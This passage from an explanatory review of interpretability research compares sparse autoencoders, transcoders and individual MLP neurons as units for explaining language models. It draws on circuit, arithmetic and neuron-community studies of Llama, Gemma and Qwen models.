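*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the first term keeps the autoencoder from producing sparse labels that lose the original activation. The second term is an L1 penalty, which also made the sentiment neuron easy to find, but here it applies to activations instead of weights. Each column of *D* is a direction in the language model's activation space, so a learned feature is a single unit in the autoencoder and a direction in the model.

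In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and others at Anthropic applied this method to the neurons of a small one-layer language model and found the learned features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that learned features also scored higher than neurons in later automated tests.

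### Problems with learned features

The L1 penalty makes active features too weak. Suppose a feature's true value is 1 and the penalty has λ = 0.2. The autoencoder then minimises (1 − *f*)² + 0.2*f*, which gives *f* = 0.9. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes variants that avoid this, such as TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest features.

Sparsity can also distort what a feature means. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog activates both at strength 1. Representing them with two features gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing midway between them can represent both at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The "dog" feature may therefore absorb the "animal" signal, leaving an "animal" feature that does not activate on text about dogs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase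 in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites evidence that this absorption occurs in standard autoencoders and that nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones reduces it.

The reconstruction also leaves things out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a model's activations at one layer with a copy from the autoencoders of that year. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points also learn mostly different features, as Shabalin and Piotrowski report from work by Paulo and Belrose.

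Simpler methods matched or beat sparse autoencoders in benchmarks in 2025. Kantamneni and others found that autoencoder features did no better than logistic regression across 113 classification tasks. AxBench found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

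The comparison with logistic regression isn't decisive, because that method needs labelled examples of the concept, while an autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to label. But learned features seem to offer little advantage if someone already knows what to look for.

### Measuring neurons before the output projection

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly. Earlier work compared learned features with the outputs of MLP layers instead of the neurons' own activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Arora and colleagues studied, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, and an output matrix turns their activations into the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream.

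The difference matters because each neuron affects nearly all of those outputs. If only one neuron changes, a researcher looking at the outputs sees thousands of small effects instead of one large one. The architecture also gives the neurons a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They looked for the smallest group of units, or circuit, that preserves this preference when all the other units of the same kind are fixed at their averages. If *m* is the preference, the measure is

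faithfulness = (*m* with the circuit − *m* with no units) / (*m* with all units − *m* with no units).

Suppose the full model's preference is 4, the circuit alone gives 3.8, and fixing every unit at its average gives 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. Fixing only the circuit's units at their averages tests whether the circuit is complete. If it is, the preference should disappear.

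Circuits of neurons measured before the output matrix were about 100 times smaller than circuits measured after it, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. That gap closed when Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance with a better method, called RelP. RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the singular and plural sentences by the rate at which the activation affects the preference. If a neuron changes by 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the preference, its score is 0.2. To make this estimate more reliable, RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones fitted to the sentence.

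With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. However, the sentences followed four simple templates, and a small circuit can still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined what the neurons do. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named another state's capital.

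Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 questions about state capitals. This result is closer to the original idea of a concept neuron than most recent ones, though the neuron seems to control a step in the computation more than it represents a particular capital.

### Adding months with 28 neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more complex computation in the same model. When asked what month is six months after August, Llama first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

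The model represents a sum *n* as positions on several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the position is

(cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*)).

On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 has the same position as 4, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and circles with longer periods help to tell 14 from 4. The 28 neurons fall into clusters, each of which computes the position on one circle.

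To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's activation from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem. More than 60% of the time, the model then gave the sum from the months question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It often had the right sum even when it named the wrong month.

Both kinds of unit are needed to describe this result. Feucht and colleagues first searched for the directions that carried the sum, then identified the neurons whose outputs lined up with those directions. The circles lie along directions in the residual stream, and the neurons compute the positions on the circles. One of the 28 neurons alone would show only part of the calculation on one circle.

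### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Arora and colleagues, like Feucht and colleagues, chose which tasks to study. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead derived groups of neurons from data. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B most affected the predicted next word. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups, which they call communities.

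One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, one in each of six layers. To measure how much removing them changes the predictions, Shilov and colleagues used the KL divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each next word *w* before and after the change. If a model was certain of a word, a divergence of 4.99 (with natural logarithms) would mean that the word's probability had fallen to 0.7%. A divergence of 0.053 would leave it at 95%. The table gives results for 8,000 prompts that end in "an".

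| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four that are nearly always important | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except those four and the six | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six neurons are thus nearly enough to reproduce the contribution of these layers, which have 86,016 neurons. After "Diagnostic services play an", removing the six changed the model's top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". Oddly, this did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in these layers. The other neurons may push the model towards words like "crucial", which fit the meaning but not the article "an".

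None of the six neurons is necessary on its own. In a smaller test that kept only this community and the four always-important neurons, the divergence was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07. With only the strongest neuron present, the divergence was 0.68, but the other five could almost fully compensate for that neuron's removal. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

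Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities, but these explain only a small part of what the model does. Some community of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3%. Randomly shuffled groups reached about 3% on the one-layer test, so part of the 10.3% can be reached without real communities.

The true share could be higher, because Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last position in each prompt and their algorithm may miss some groups. But most of the groups it found have narrow functions. In an automated classification, 42.3% completed common phrases such as "make up", 19.5% suppressed particular words, and only 9.0% concerned a topic such as football. This evidence supports using groups of neurons to explain local rules of language more than it supports using them to explain broad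 concepts like sentiment.

### Neurons in disguise

If neurons work so well in circuits, learned features may work partly because they copy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates an MLP layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input.

Each transcoder feature has an input direction, which activates it, and an output direction, which it adds to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared both with the corresponding directions of every neuron. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, since each has its own input direction. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found a distinct cluster of features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. These "neuron features" are a small share of the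 features in most transcoders and are rare in early layers, but they account for about half of all feature activity in late layers.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, about 22,000 had a match, and slightly fewer than half of those were neuron features. Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only about doubled the number of matched features. The original layer has 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately.

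The transcoder was a poor copy of the real layer in how it responded to small changes in its input. The similarity between their responses was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that matched neurons reached the same 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05 and hardly improved the full transcoder.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched the arithmetic neurons identified by Feucht and colleagues. Removing these features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while other features that wrote to the same directions had no strong effect.

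Transcoders still reproduce a layer's output more accurately than neurons do, although a few dozen of the strongest neurons, with a trained correction to their output, preserved the model's predictions better. Transcoders also have features for specific two-word phrases. For 1,500 such phrases, the selected transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron almost never did. When translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each responded to several things. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that responded only to red. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

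### Does each neuron have one main job?

Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and concedes that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include.

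Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, also disputes its example of a car signal that spreads into dog units. The paper claimed that later layers recover the car signal, but Cammarata now says that nothing in the network recovers it. That removes a famous example of superposition in a real network, though the toy models still show that superposition can occur.

The essay's alternative explanation is that neurons come to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". It looks polysemantic to someone who sees only the first and last stages. But a neuron with this history would still be hard to label with one concept.

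*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had only one role or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though some were truly polysemantic.

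Their descriptions of neurons were also far better than those of 2023. A judge model that read a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could fix.

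The remaining 7.8% of activations still involve a great many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also reports that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models route tokens to experts.

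These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit of Arora and colleagues. That circuit has to preserve only the preference for one verb form over another, whereas the 286,000 neurons have to preserve nearly everything the model predicts. A specific behaviour can have a short explanation in terms of neurons even if a complete account of one prediction would be extremely long.

A neuron may also seem to have many meanings because researchers look only at what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required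 changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that in practical tests, neurons with no extra training generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons' output directions as steering vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods.

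Neurons exist only in a model's MLP layers, so even if most turn out to be readable, attention and the residual stream need other units. Dan Balsam is chief technology officer of Goodfire, the company behind the work of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he described MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, and predicted that researchers would use different methods for the residual stream and for attention.
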